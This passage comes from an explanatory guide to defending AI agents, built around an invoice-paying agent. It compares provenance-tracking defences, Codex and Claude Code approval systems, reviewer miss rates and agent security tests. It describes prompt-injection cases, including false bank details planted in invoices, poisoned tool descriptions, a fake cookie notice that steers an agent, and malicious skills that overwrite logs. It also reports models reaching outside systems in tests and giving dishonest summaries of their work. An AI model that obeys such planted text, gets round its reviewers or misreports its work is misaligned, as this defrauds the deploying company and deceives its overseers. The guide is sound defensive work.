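The researchers also ran eight full benchmarks with three models. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in another 14. On AgentDojo, its rate was between 0% and 8.1%, and the agent with PACE solved nearly as many tasks as the undefended agent. On MCPTox, which tests poisoned tool descriptions, attacks succeeded in at most 2.7% of cases with PACE and in 8.8% to 46.4% with Progent. PACE's developers ran these comparisons themselves, and Progent did much better in its own developers'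 tests.

PACE did worse on a harder version of the InjecAgent benchmark, where 30.8% of attacks still succeeded with the GPT model. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, it solved almost as many tasks as the undefended agent in the full test but only half as many in a smaller test of 1,167 cases. Li and colleagues note that the smaller test has a different mix of tasks.

An automated search for attacks adapted to the defence succeeded in 21 of 30 cases without PACE and in none with it. With only 30 cases, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11%.

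PACE's matching can detect an exact copy of a secret and some encoded copies, but not a paraphrase, a translation or a value split into pieces. With an invoice, it could trace an account number that the model copied from the PDF, but might not trace the supplier's claim if the model reworded it.

*Flowsh* (2026) applies similar tracking to agents that use a shell. It follows data between files and network addresses, so it can allow a command in one situation and block it in another. No attack succeeded in its tests, even when the attackers fully controlled the model's output after an injection.

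### False data where the policy allows it

None of these designs can check whether a permitted value is true. Garby and colleagues ran 1,296 attacks on an agent built on their own interpreter, and two succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a text file and pay as it instructed, and the agent followed a false payment request that the attacker had substituted for the file's contents.

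The CaMeL paper describes the same case and places it outside the attacks the design is meant to stop. That is a fair limit for a defence against planted instructions, but it leaves out a common kind of fraud. A design that tracks sources can stop such a payment only by refusing account numbers from untrusted files, which would also block payment of genuine bills.

For the invoice agent, the company can accept that refusal because its ledger is a better source of account details. The agent should pay only to accounts in the ledger, and a clerk should confirm any change of bank by calling the supplier on a number already on file. The amount needs a similar check, because a supplier who bills the full £552 but delivers only 30 of the 40 boxes passes the policy unless the program also compares the invoice with a delivery record that the company wrote.

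### Who writes the policies

The CaMeL paper says plainly that it has not solved prompt injection. Willison reports that it also acknowledges that users have to write and maintain the security policies, and that they may stop reading approval requests if they receive too many. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is uneasy about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

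Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of APIs could end up with duplicate and inconsistent rules. They suggest keeping the rules in one place and making them stricter for irreversible actions. Progent reduces the work by having a model write the rules, but someone still has to notice when a rule is too broad. On ASB, rules written by people reduced attack success to 0%, compared with 3.9% for the model's rules.

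Garby and colleagues let the planning model make exceptions by declaring in the program that a particular untrusted value may go into a sensitive call, but only before the model has read any outside data. With one model, these exceptions raised completed banking runs from 30 to 36 out of 48. They also allowed the two attacks that succeeded, both of which the same agent blocked when it could make no exceptions.

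The invoice agent's policies are short because it has only a few tools and one kind of task. The company could write them in an afternoon and have the finance manager check them. An assistant with access to a person's entire email and calendar would need many more policies, and its user would probably accept whatever policies the vendor provided.

### When the plan depends on the data

Fixed plans fail when the agent has to learn what to do from the data. Xiang and colleagues give the example of an agent trying to retrieve sales figures from an API whose address has changed. The agent needs to read the new documentation and try again, but a fixed plan may repeat the failed call forever. An agent that repairs software has a similar problem because each test result determines its next step.

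Benchmarks can hide this weakness. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a new plan or policy along the way, according to Xiang and colleagues. Li, Wen and Shi (2026) wrote 60 open-ended tasks for *AgentDyn* that require planning during the work, and found that almost all of the ten defences they tested were either insecure or blocked too much. CaMeL solved no AgentDyn tasks with two models and 3.75% with the third when PACE's developers ran it.

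Foerster and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the CaMeL paper, argue that many tasks of this kind are more predictable than they seem. Their planner writes a program with branches for possible situations, such as a cookie notice that covers a web page. The programs were 213 lines long, compared with about 52 on AgentDojo, and roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that didn't run. With five attempts per task, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of the larger models. The researchers expect better planning models to raise this figure.

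Xiang and colleagues consider branches insufficient because nobody can list every possible error in advance. An attacker may also be able to choose the branch. Foerster and colleagues demonstrated this with a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The notice led the agent to a malicious website through a step already in its plan.

*Trident* (2026) lets outside data change the plan, but limits by how much. Its planner never reads untrusted text. It can put questions to a reading model, which answers from a fixed set of options, and each answer uses up part of a budget. A yes-or-no answer costs one bit. Trident has a second budget for signals such as failed calls, which an attacker could also use to influence the planner. If the budgets are β and σ bits, an attacker can choose between at most

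$$2^{\beta+\sigma}$$

different sequences of visible actions. With ten bits in total, that is 1,024 sequences. The researchers proved this bound and checked the proof in Lean. Some of those sequences could still be harmful, so a separate model writes a policy from the user's request before anyone reads the data, within limits set by an administrator.

The researchers' main example resembles the invoice agent's work. A manager forwards a caterer's email to an employee, who asks the agent to handle whatever it requests. The email contains an invoice and a false notice of new bank details. Trident takes the account number from the company's own vendor records, so the notice has no effect. But no trusted record gives the amount, so Trident can only cap it, here at $5,000. An attacker could still inflate a smaller invoice up to the cap.

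On 45 tasks of this kind, Trident completed between 54% and 74% under attack, depending on the model. On average, it completed more than any other defence tested. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the calls that Trident referred to them.

The invoice agent rarely needs this flexibility, because reading an invoice, finding the purchase and comparing the totals are the same steps every week.

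## Deciding which actions need approval

Even if the invoice agent follows the same steps every week, the company has to decide which of them can run without anyone's agreement. Reading an invoice does no damage, whereas a payment may be impossible to recover. Four things can decide whether a tool call runs:

| What decides | How it works | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule | Code compares the call with a list | Refuse every change of bank details | Misses cases that nobody wrote down |
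| A sandbox limit | The operating system blocks access | A script can't open the payroll folder | Can't judge actions inside the limit |
| A second model | A model compares the call with a written policy | Stop an email that mentions another supplier's prices | Makes mistakes |
| A person | Someone reads a request and answers it | The finance manager approves a payment | Attention fades |

Codex and Claude Code use all four, but in a different order.

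### How Codex orders the checks

By default, Codex runs a command without asking if it can run inside the sandbox. It asks for approval before calls that would cross the sandbox boundary, for example by using the network or writing outside the workspace.

Users can add rules for commands that begin with particular words. According to OpenAI, a rule can let such a command run outside the sandbox, require a question each time, or forbid it. If several rules match, Codex applies the strictest. In outline:

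```
if a rule forbids the command:                    refuse
if a rule requires a question:                    ask the reviewer
if a rule allows it outside the sandbox:          run it
if it can run inside the sandbox:                 run it there
otherwise:                                        ask the reviewer
```

By default, the user reviews actions that need approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the alternative, a second agent that receives the user's messages, the relevant tool calls with their outputs, and the exact request. It can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions if the policy permits them. OpenAI says high-risk actions also need enough authorisation from the user, and the policy denies critical ones. After a denial, the main agent must find a safer method or ask the user.

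### How Claude Code orders the checks

Claude Code begins with rules. Anthropic gives the order as deny, ask, allow, and the first match decides. Auto mode, which is now the usual starting mode for interactive sessions, then adds a second model that Anthropic calls the classifier. Anthropic's *Permission modes* sets out the sequence, which has some exceptions but mostly works like this:

```
if a deny rule matches:                           refuse
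if an ask rule matches:                           ask the person
if an allow rule matches:                         run it
if it only reads, or edits the working folder:    run it
otherwise:                                        ask the classifier
```

This list determines whether a command starts. Claude Code's optional sandbox works independently of the list and limits what the command can reach.

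Auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to permit any code, such as a rule for all Python commands, because the model could otherwise put any action in a script and avoid the classifier.

The two reviewing models receive different inputs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results or the agent's explanations. A sentence hidden in a PDF therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations can't sway its decision. But the classifier also can't trace where a value came from. If the agent tries to credit order 4471, the classifier can't determine whether the order number came from the ledger or the agent made it up.

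Codex's reviewer can check this because it receives tool outputs, but those outputs can also expose it to planted text. When Anthropic added tool results and the agent's explanations to its classifier's input, the classifier did worse on a test of actions that went beyond the user's request.

### When a reviewer fails

Codex and Claude Code both block an action if the reviewing model gives no usable answer. In Codex, this includes reviews that crash, time out or return something unreadable. After a timeout, Codex also tells the main agent that the delay doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

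The number of refusals needs a limit as well, or an agent could keep rewording a harmful request until one version passed. Codex ends the turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

An unattended agent has nobody to approve its actions. According to OpenAI, Codex's scheduled jobs usually run without approval requests, so a call that needs to leave the sandbox fails. In Claude Code, a blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. If the invoice agent runs overnight, its harness should queue each refused email for the clerk. Otherwise the supplier never receives the query and nobody at the company finds out.

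### Approval fatigue

People who answer many permission requests tend to stop reading them. In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97%.

Most requests are for harmless commands that even a careful reader would approve, so neither figure proves carelessness. OpenAI's reviewing model approved 99.1% of the requests it received.

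Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, it changed the text of one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

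The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so a finance manager who protects the company's money may do better. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells the product that won. Still, a company that relies on approvals should test its own staff before assuming they catch most bad requests.

Fatigue also leads people to loosen their settings. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". When OpenAI investigated reports of deleted files in July, most involved full access without a sandbox or Auto-review, according to a statement that Willison (2026) quotes.

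### From 100 prompts to 16

A sandbox reduces the number of permission prompts because the harness can let commands run freely inside it. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut these prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. A session with 100 prompts would then have 16, which at ten seconds each would take less than three minutes instead of nearly 17. The user would also stay well below the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers did worst.

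The 84% is the drop in approval requests, and harmful actions may not have fallen by the same share. Suppose the user would have rejected three of the original 100 requests. If all three cross the sandbox's boundary, they are now among the 16 remaining requests, where they are easier to notice. But if two of them delete files inside the workspace, those two now run without approval. The company therefore needs to know what the 84 unreviewed actions could damage and keep copies of any files at risk.

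A model reviewer reduces interruptions further. Trębacz and colleagues describe an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found a safer method in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three, compared with the 720 interruptions that manual approval would have required.

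### How often the reviewing models are wrong

A reviewer can miss a harmful action or raise a false alarm about a harmless one. Anthropic published rates for both, and BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test with much worse results. OpenAI has published a miss rate for Auto-review:

| Reviewer | Who measured it | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
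| Auto mode | Anthropic | 10,000 real tool calls by its employees | 0.4% false alarms |
| Auto mode | Anthropic | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% missed |
| Auto mode | Anthropic | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% missed |
| Auto mode | Outside researchers | 253 deliberately ambiguous cases | 81.0% missed, 19.8% false alarms |
| Auto-review | OpenAI | Artificial cases of going beyond the user's request | 9.7% missed |

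The 17% comes from about nine misses among only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

The stress test targeted this weakness by placing permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so its 81% miss rate is a poor estimate for everyday work. But it does show that the rate can rise far above 17% when a request is vague, such as "sort out this supplier's account".

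Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the project and where data was going, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never received some of the attacks included in that result, so the improvement wasn't limited to known examples.

A low success rate for prompt injection may be due mostly to the model's own resistance, not the reviewer. In the evaluation where none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, only 0.09% succeeded on average without auto mode. Auto-review made a larger difference with Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing the rate from 19.03% under full access to 5.83%. Trajectory Labs ran these tests for Anthropic and left out the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions.

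### What error rates mean when harm is rare

Suppose a reviewer checks N actions and a share p of them are harmful. If it misses a share m of the harmful ones and blocks a share f of the harmless ones, the expected errors are

$$\text{misses}=Npm \qquad \text{false alarms}=N(1-p)f$$

Auto mode's reviewer has a published miss rate of 17% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. If ten of 10,000 actions are harmful, it would on average miss 1.7 of them (10 × 0.17) and block the other 8.3, along with about 40 harmless actions (9,990 × 0.004). Only about one block in six would be correct, despite the low false-alarm rate.

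Auto mode gets its low false-alarm rate by working in two stages. A fast check errs towards blocking, and a slower check with written reasoning reconsiders whatever the fast one flagged. The table applies the published rates to the same 10,000 actions:

| Reviewer | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, fast check alone | 0.7 | 849 | 1% |
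| Auto mode, both checks | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
| Auto mode, at the stress test's rates | 8.1 | 1,978 | 0.1% |
| Anthropic's paid testers | 8.6 | Not published | Unknown |

The fast check alone misses fewer harmful actions but blocks about 20 times as many harmless ones. If a person had to inspect all 849, fatigue would return. Claude Code avoids this by giving the agent the reason for a block and letting it try another way, so most false alarms lead only to a retry.

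These are averages over an assumed number of harmful actions, and the rates come from different samples. If misses are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten harmful actions gets through both checks is $1-0.83^{10}$, or about 84%.

A firm limit on what the agent can do reduces missed harmful actions more than a slightly better reviewer would. If the agent's credentials make eight of the ten harmful actions impossible, the expected number of misses falls from 1.7 to 0.34. That number doesn't measure how bad the misses would be, since one could be a clumsy email and another a payment to a criminal.

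### Sorting the invoice agent's actions

Anthropic graded harm in flagged Claude Code sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file in the workspace scored 0 because the user could reverse it. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

The company can sort the invoice agent's actions in a similar way by asking whether they can be undone, what they could cost and who would be affected. The table includes some powers that the agent would have only if the company chose to grant them:

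| Action | Can it be undone? | Possible cost | Who is affected | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the current invoice and purchase | Nothing to undo | Little, if the agent can't send them elsewhere | The company | Allow |
| Run a calculation | Yes, the harness destroys the sandbox | Seconds of computing time | Nobody | Allow inside the sandbox |
| Write a report to its own folder | Yes | A clerk's time, or more if someone acts on a false figure | The finance team | Allow |
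| Send a standard query | No | Some embarrassment | One supplier | Allow one per invoice; code sets the recipient and text |
| Send a freely worded email | No | Leaked prices or a false promise | One or more suppliers | A second model checks the draft and a clerk sends it |
| Record a credit note | Usually, with a correcting entry | The amount of the credit | The company and one supplier | A clerk approves each one |
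| Pay an invoice | Often not | The amount paid | The company and one supplier | Code checks the account and amount, then the manager approves |
| Change bank details | Only until the next payment | Every later payment to that supplier | The company and one supplier | Refuse; a clerk makes the change after calling the supplier |
| Delete an original invoice | Only from a backup | A missed payment or lost evidence | The company and one supplier | Refuse, with a read-only folder |

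An action counts as reversible only if somebody will notice the mistake in time to undo its effects. A clerk can restore an old account number in a minute, but a payment may already have gone to the wrong account, and the complaint may not arrive until a month later. Changing bank details therefore gets a stricter rule than recording a credit note.

The second model has a small role here because the agent has few kinds of action and code can check most of them. A programming agent, by contrast, runs thousands of different commands, too many for anyone to write a rule for each.

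Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* says the classifier treats a user's statement such as "don't push until I review" as a reason to block, but the statement can be lost when the conversation is compacted. A deny rule remains in force after compaction, and neither the classifier nor anything the user says later can override it. For shell commands, though, a deny rule only filters the command's text, so it doesn't replace a restricted credential.

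An approval should cover one exact call. For a payment, the request should show the supplier, account number and amount next to the ledger's figures, and the harness should request approval again if any of them changes. NVIDIA recommends never saving an approval for later use, because an attacker could exploit a permission that someone gave for a good reason. OpenAI is less strict with its own staff, who can approve a type of action for a whole session, according to its *Running Codex safely*. That may be reasonable for repeated software tests, but someone who approves one supplier's payment hasn't checked the next one.

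### More questions or firmer limits

A person can know things that no rule contains. For example, the finance manager may remember that a supplier went out of business last month, or that the company agreed to a higher price by phone. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

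But that argument holds only if people review each request carefully, and few can keep that up for 100 requests. They also have to understand what they're approving, which Anthropic didn't expect of Cowork's users. Firm limits apply whether or not the user pays attention or understands the request.

Limits also have drawbacks. Someone has to maintain them, and users who find them too tight may switch to full access. A payment can also fall within the limits even though the goods never arrived. For most agents, it is better to use limits to prevent harm that should never happen, and to ask people to approve only a few decisions that they can judge.

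NVIDIA recommends a similar arrangement. A company-wide list blocks access to critical files, and no approval can override it. The agent works freely in its workspace, except on settings files. A short list permits specific operations outside the workspace. A person decides everything else case by case.

How an agent asks for approval may also matter. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections are probably about the approach rather than safety, but the difference suggests that people read plans more closely. The invoice agent could show the clerk the week's six unusual emails together, each beside the invoice and the purchase, instead of interrupting six times.

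If the clerk still gets too many routine approval requests, OpenAI recommends correcting the sandbox boundary before teaching a reviewer to approve them. For example, the invoice agent's script doesn't need to request access to the ledger, because the harness has already copied the matching purchase record into the sandbox.

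## Testing the assembled agent

Each of these limits can work on its own and still fail in the finished agent. The file reader may block access to the payroll folder while a Python script can still open it, or an update to the harness may remove a check. A company can find such gaps by running the whole agent on a test machine, with both ordinary tasks and attacks, and recording what changes.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

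The test needs a list of forbidden outcomes that code can check afterwards. For example, code can search the mail log for any email sent to an address outside the supplier file. A requirement such as "the agent resists prompt injection" is too vague to check this way.

Dehghantanha lists seven goals an attacker might have, which can remind a builder of outcomes that are easy to forget. Besides data theft and fraud, they include running up the victim's computing bill and planting something, such as a note in memory, that keeps working in later sessions. For the invoice agent, the list of outcomes might be:

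| Forbidden outcome | Where the test looks |
|---|---|
| One supplier's prices reach another | Outgoing mail and network traffic |
| A bank account number changes | The ledger, before and after |
| An original invoice changes or disappears | The incoming folder, before and after |
| A script opens a file outside its sandbox | The operating system's record of opened files |
| A bank account number enters long-term memory | The memory files |
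| A job makes more than 100 model calls | The harness's log |
| The report gives an account number that isn't in the ledger | The report and the ledger |
| The report mentions an email that the agent never sent | The report and the mail log |

Dehghantanha also proposes measures that a company can calculate from an agent's recorded actions, including an "Unsafe Action Rate" and a "Time-to-Contain". For example, the company could measure how long its staff take to revoke the agent's credential after a test payment goes to the wrong account.

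### Running one test

A single test could follow this outline:

```
restore the test machine from a snapshot
confirm that it can't reach the internet or any live system
add the test's documents and some decoy secrets
start monitoring from outside the agent
give the agent its task
wait until it finishes or the time limit passes
check every forbidden outcome
check whether the agent did the legitimate work
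copy the logs to another machine
```

A snapshot is a saved copy of the machine's entire state. Unless testers restore it between tests, a note the agent saved during the first test could change the result of the second.

The decoys are invented prices and keys that contain unique text. If that text turns up in an outgoing message, the agent has leaked it. A search for exact text misses a paraphrase, so a person should also read a sample of the messages.

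Testers shouldn't assume that the machine is isolated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. An invoice agent on a badly isolated machine could send false queries to real suppliers. Before starting the agent, the tester should use an ordinary program to confirm that the machine can't reach an outside address or the live mail server.

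Anthropic found the fourth case later, because its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed some runs with internet access. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Recording every network connection during a test is much less work than reconstructing the connections afterwards.

Many of the test jobs should contain no attack, because an agent that refuses to send any email would pass most of the security checks but be useless to the finance team. For these jobs, the company can use old invoices whose correct results it already knows, including awkward ones such as an invoice that covers three orders.

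The company is also testing the agent's own account of its work. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's June system card (the document a developer publishes with a new model's test results), reports that Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases in one evaluation, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Even the lower rate would produce about 14 dishonest summaries in 300 jobs, so a tester who relied on them could miss failures.

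### Agents as operating systems

Pirch and colleagues tested four agents in this way in 2026. They began by comparing agents with operating systems, which have had to contain untrusted users and programs for decades:

| Operating system | Agent |
|---|---|
| User | Language model |
| Kernel | Harness |
| System calls | Tools |
| Programs | Skills |
| Memory | Context |
| Disk | Files |
| Network connection | Gateway for incoming and outgoing messages |
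| Scheduler | Timed jobs |

The language model is to the harness what a user is to an operating system, because neither the model nor the user should be fully trusted. A good operating system protects its kernel and other people's files even if a user falls for a phishing email. A harness should likewise enforce its limits even if the model does exactly what an attacker wants.

Agents lack some protections that operating systems provide. An operating system gives each running program its own memory, but the four agents put the results of successive tools in one shared context. Operating systems can also make a log append-only, so that a program can add entries but not erase them. Most agents write their logs to an ordinary file that a malicious skill can overwrite.

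A processor can also block code from running in memory marked as data. A model's context has no equivalent protection, so Pirch and colleagues want the harness to label untrusted data and check tool calls outside the model.

### Sixteen attacks on four agents

The researchers chose the most popular GitHub project from each of four categories. OpenClaw represents agents with many features. IronClaw is a security-focused version written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. It runs many of its tools in WebAssembly sandboxes. Nanobot keeps its core loop under 6,000 lines of code. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container.

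Each agent had its own virtual machine, which the researchers restored from a snapshot before every run. All four agents used Qwen3.5-122B and mostly default settings. The researchers turned on Nanobot's sandbox because its documentation recommends doing so.

They observed the agents with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel. These programs record events such as file writes and network connections as they happen, including actions the agent later undoes. A monitor attached to one process can miss other programs that the process starts. It can also miss Docker containers, because Docker starts them from a separate background program. The researchers extended their monitoring to cover both.

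They wrote 16 attack scenarios. In 11, the attacker could send the agent messages. In the other five, the attack came through an installed skill. An attack counted as successful if it reached its goal in any of up to three trials:

| Protection tested | Scenarios | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over which commands and code run | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
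| Separation between users, skills and memory | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Sandbox | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Limits on messages and web requests | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Protection of logs | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Successful attacks** | **16** | **16** | **11** | **7** | **7** |

Attacks succeeded in seven scenarios against both IronClaw and Nanobot, but four scenarios didn't apply to IronClaw and one didn't apply to Nanobot, so the success rates were 7 of 12 and 7 of 15. IronClaw avoided some attacks because it lacked the features they needed, which is a legitimate way to be safer.

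All four agents revealed one user's private data to another. The design error is storing all users' conversations together, and the remedy is a separate store and workspace for each user. All four also messaged people who had never contacted them, although their developers had built them to reply to incoming messages. A harness can prevent this by setting the recipient of each reply itself, as the invoice agent's harness does when it looks up the supplier's address.

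Sandboxes made the clearest difference. Nanobot's sandbox blocked all five attacks in that group, while OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, blocked none. IronClaw and NemoClaw each had one gap. IronClaw could change its own configuration, and NemoClaw revealed its system prompt.

OpenClaw's documentation includes a formal threat model, and its software includes a security audit. But the audit recognised a risky function call only if the programmer had laid it out in one particular way. A company that relied on the documentation would have expected much more protection than the software provided.

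The attackers in these tests had considerable access. A supplier who can only send PDFs can't chat with the invoice agent or install a skill. The researchers also used only one messaging service per agent and didn't test complicated chains of attacks. They reported the weaknesses to the developers, so later versions may be less vulnerable.

Three trials can also miss an attack that sometimes works. An attack with a 20% success rate would fail in all three about half the time ($0.8^3\approx0.51$). This matters less where the sandbox blocked the attack, because the sandbox applies the same rule on every attempt.

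### How much the model mattered

Pirch and colleagues repeated the scenarios on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three other models. The table gives the number of successful attacks:

| Model | OpenClaw | IronClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 16 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 6 |

The researchers conclude that a substantial part of the attacks hardly depend on the choice of model. IronClaw's results support this. OpenClaw's are less clear, since GPT-5.5 stopped 11 attacks that had worked with Qwen. However, because of the cost, the researchers didn't adapt their prompts to the new models when they tested OpenClaw, so more of those attacks might have succeeded if they had. On IronClaw, a simple rewording overcame Gemini 2.5 Pro's one refusal.

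The attack that GPT-5.5 stopped on IronClaw was meant to reveal another user's secret. The model retrieved the secret but redacted parts of it in its reply. The harness had already failed by letting one user's request reach another user's data. The company should count such a run as an access control failure, since the next model may return the secret in full.

### AgentDojo

The comparisons of CaMeL, Progent and PACE all used AgentDojo, which the 2024 paper *AgentDojo* introduced with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how AgentDojo works and counts more than 900 combinations.

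The four environments are a bank, a travel service, the chat program Slack, and an office with email, a calendar and cloud storage. Each case combines a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user asks for a summary of unread emails, while the attacker wants the agent to send calendar entries to an outside server. The benchmark puts the attacker's text where an outsider could write it, such as in the body of an email.

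After each run, ordinary code inspects the environment to see whether the agent sent the email or moved the money, so no language model has to judge the result. The benchmark also gives the agent each attacker's goal as a direct request from the user, to check that the agent can carry it out. Otherwise, an agent that can't work out how to make a bank transfer would appear to resist every attempt to steal money.

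AgentDojo uses fairly simple attacks and suggests that others add harder ones. *StepGuard* (2026) describes two benchmarks that cover other cases. AgentDyn has longer tasks in which some outside instructions are helpful, so a defence can't succeed by ignoring all of them. AgentHarm tests whether the agent refuses when the user directly requests help with fraud, cybercrime or harassment.

The company can use AgentDojo's format for its own test. If it writes ten attacker goals, such as changing a bank account or obtaining a competitor's prices, and hides each goal in each of 30 invoices, it has 300 cases. It should also run the 30 invoices without the attacks to measure how much ordinary work the agent completes.

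### Testing the code the agent runs

Agents that run code need further tests. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, cite two benchmarks, CIBER and MOSAIC-Bench, as evidence that tool misuse leads to direct harm much more easily once an agent can execute code or do complex programming work. They also warn that a sequence of steps can be dangerous even when each step looks harmless. A tester therefore has to examine the full record of a job, including the arguments and results of every call.

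The company can check the sandbox's file, network and memory limits without a model by running its own harmless scripts in the sandbox. The sandbox applies fixed rules, so a few runs after every update are enough. Tests that depend on the model's choices need hundreds of runs.

When a test fails, classifying the attack by the first boundary that failed, as Jing and colleagues do, can help to find the cause. That boundary might be the one between the agent and its tools, or between the agent and the code it executes. Suppose text in a PDF gets the invoice agent to write a bad script, and the script reads a decoy file. If developers only filtered out that text, other text in a PDF could still influence the script, and the sandbox would still let the script read the file.

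### Published attack success rates

Large public competitions provide some of the best evidence about current models, because many people try to invent new attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a competition organised by the security company Gray Swan. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded, including at least one against each model.

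Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times in 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a US government centre and several AI companies helped build the competition, and its scenarios involve stolen or destroyed data, compromised systems and unintended payments. A newer contest targets the harnesses that companies sell, which comes closer to testing a finished agent.

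System cards add figures for particular uses. VentureBeat reports the results for Claude Opus 4.6 from February. *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarises a test of Claude Mythos Preview by Gray Swan and AISI, with 19 scenarios. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with attacks that people had written by hand:

| Source | Model | Setting | Attack success rate |
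|---|---|---|---|
| He and Zharmagambetov | Claude Opus 4.5 | Public competition | 0.5% |
| He and Zharmagambetov | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Public competition | 8.5% |
| VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer's screen, one attempt | 17.8% |
| VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, within 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
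| *Prompt Injection Robustness* | Claude Mythos Preview | 19 scenarios, one attempt | 0.1% |
| Digital Applied | Claude Fable 5 | Coding, attacks that adapt to the model | 0.41% |
| Saban | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Web tasks, 140 attempts | 0% |
| Saban | The same two models | Coding with malicious skills | Up to 100% |

Newer models generally do better. Digital Applied reports 2.09% for Opus 4.8 on the coding test where Fable 5 had 0.41%. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an outside prompt-injection benchmark.

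But the setting can matter more than the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attempt in the coding test but often failed when it operated a screen. Saban found the opposite pattern in models that were safe on the web but vulnerable as coding agents, and suggests that developers have trained them hardest against browser attacks. None of these tests covers an agent that reads suppliers' PDFs and queries a ledger, so the company can't just copy a figure from a system card.

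Attacks designed to defeat a particular defence usually succeed far more often than the fixed attacks in a benchmark, so a defence that scores well on the benchmark will probably do worse against an attacker who targets it.

### What a low rate means

If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. The chance is the same whether one company receives all 100 malicious PDFs or 100 companies with the same agent receive one each. An attacker who doesn't care which company is compromised can send one PDF to each, and no single company would notice repeated attempts.

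Real attempts aren't fully independent. If every attack on Opus 4.6 in the screen test had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 98% of the time, but the reported rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6%. Some scenarios probably withstand almost any number of attempts, while others fail early. An average can hide a weak scenario, so the company should look at the results for each attacker's goal separately.

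A test without a single successful attack still leaves doubt. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works well from about 30 tests upwards.

| Tests without a success | Highest rate still plausible |
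|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 140 | 2.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For 0 successes in 140 attempts, Saban gives 2.60% instead of 2.1%, because that calculation uses a more cautious type of confidence interval.

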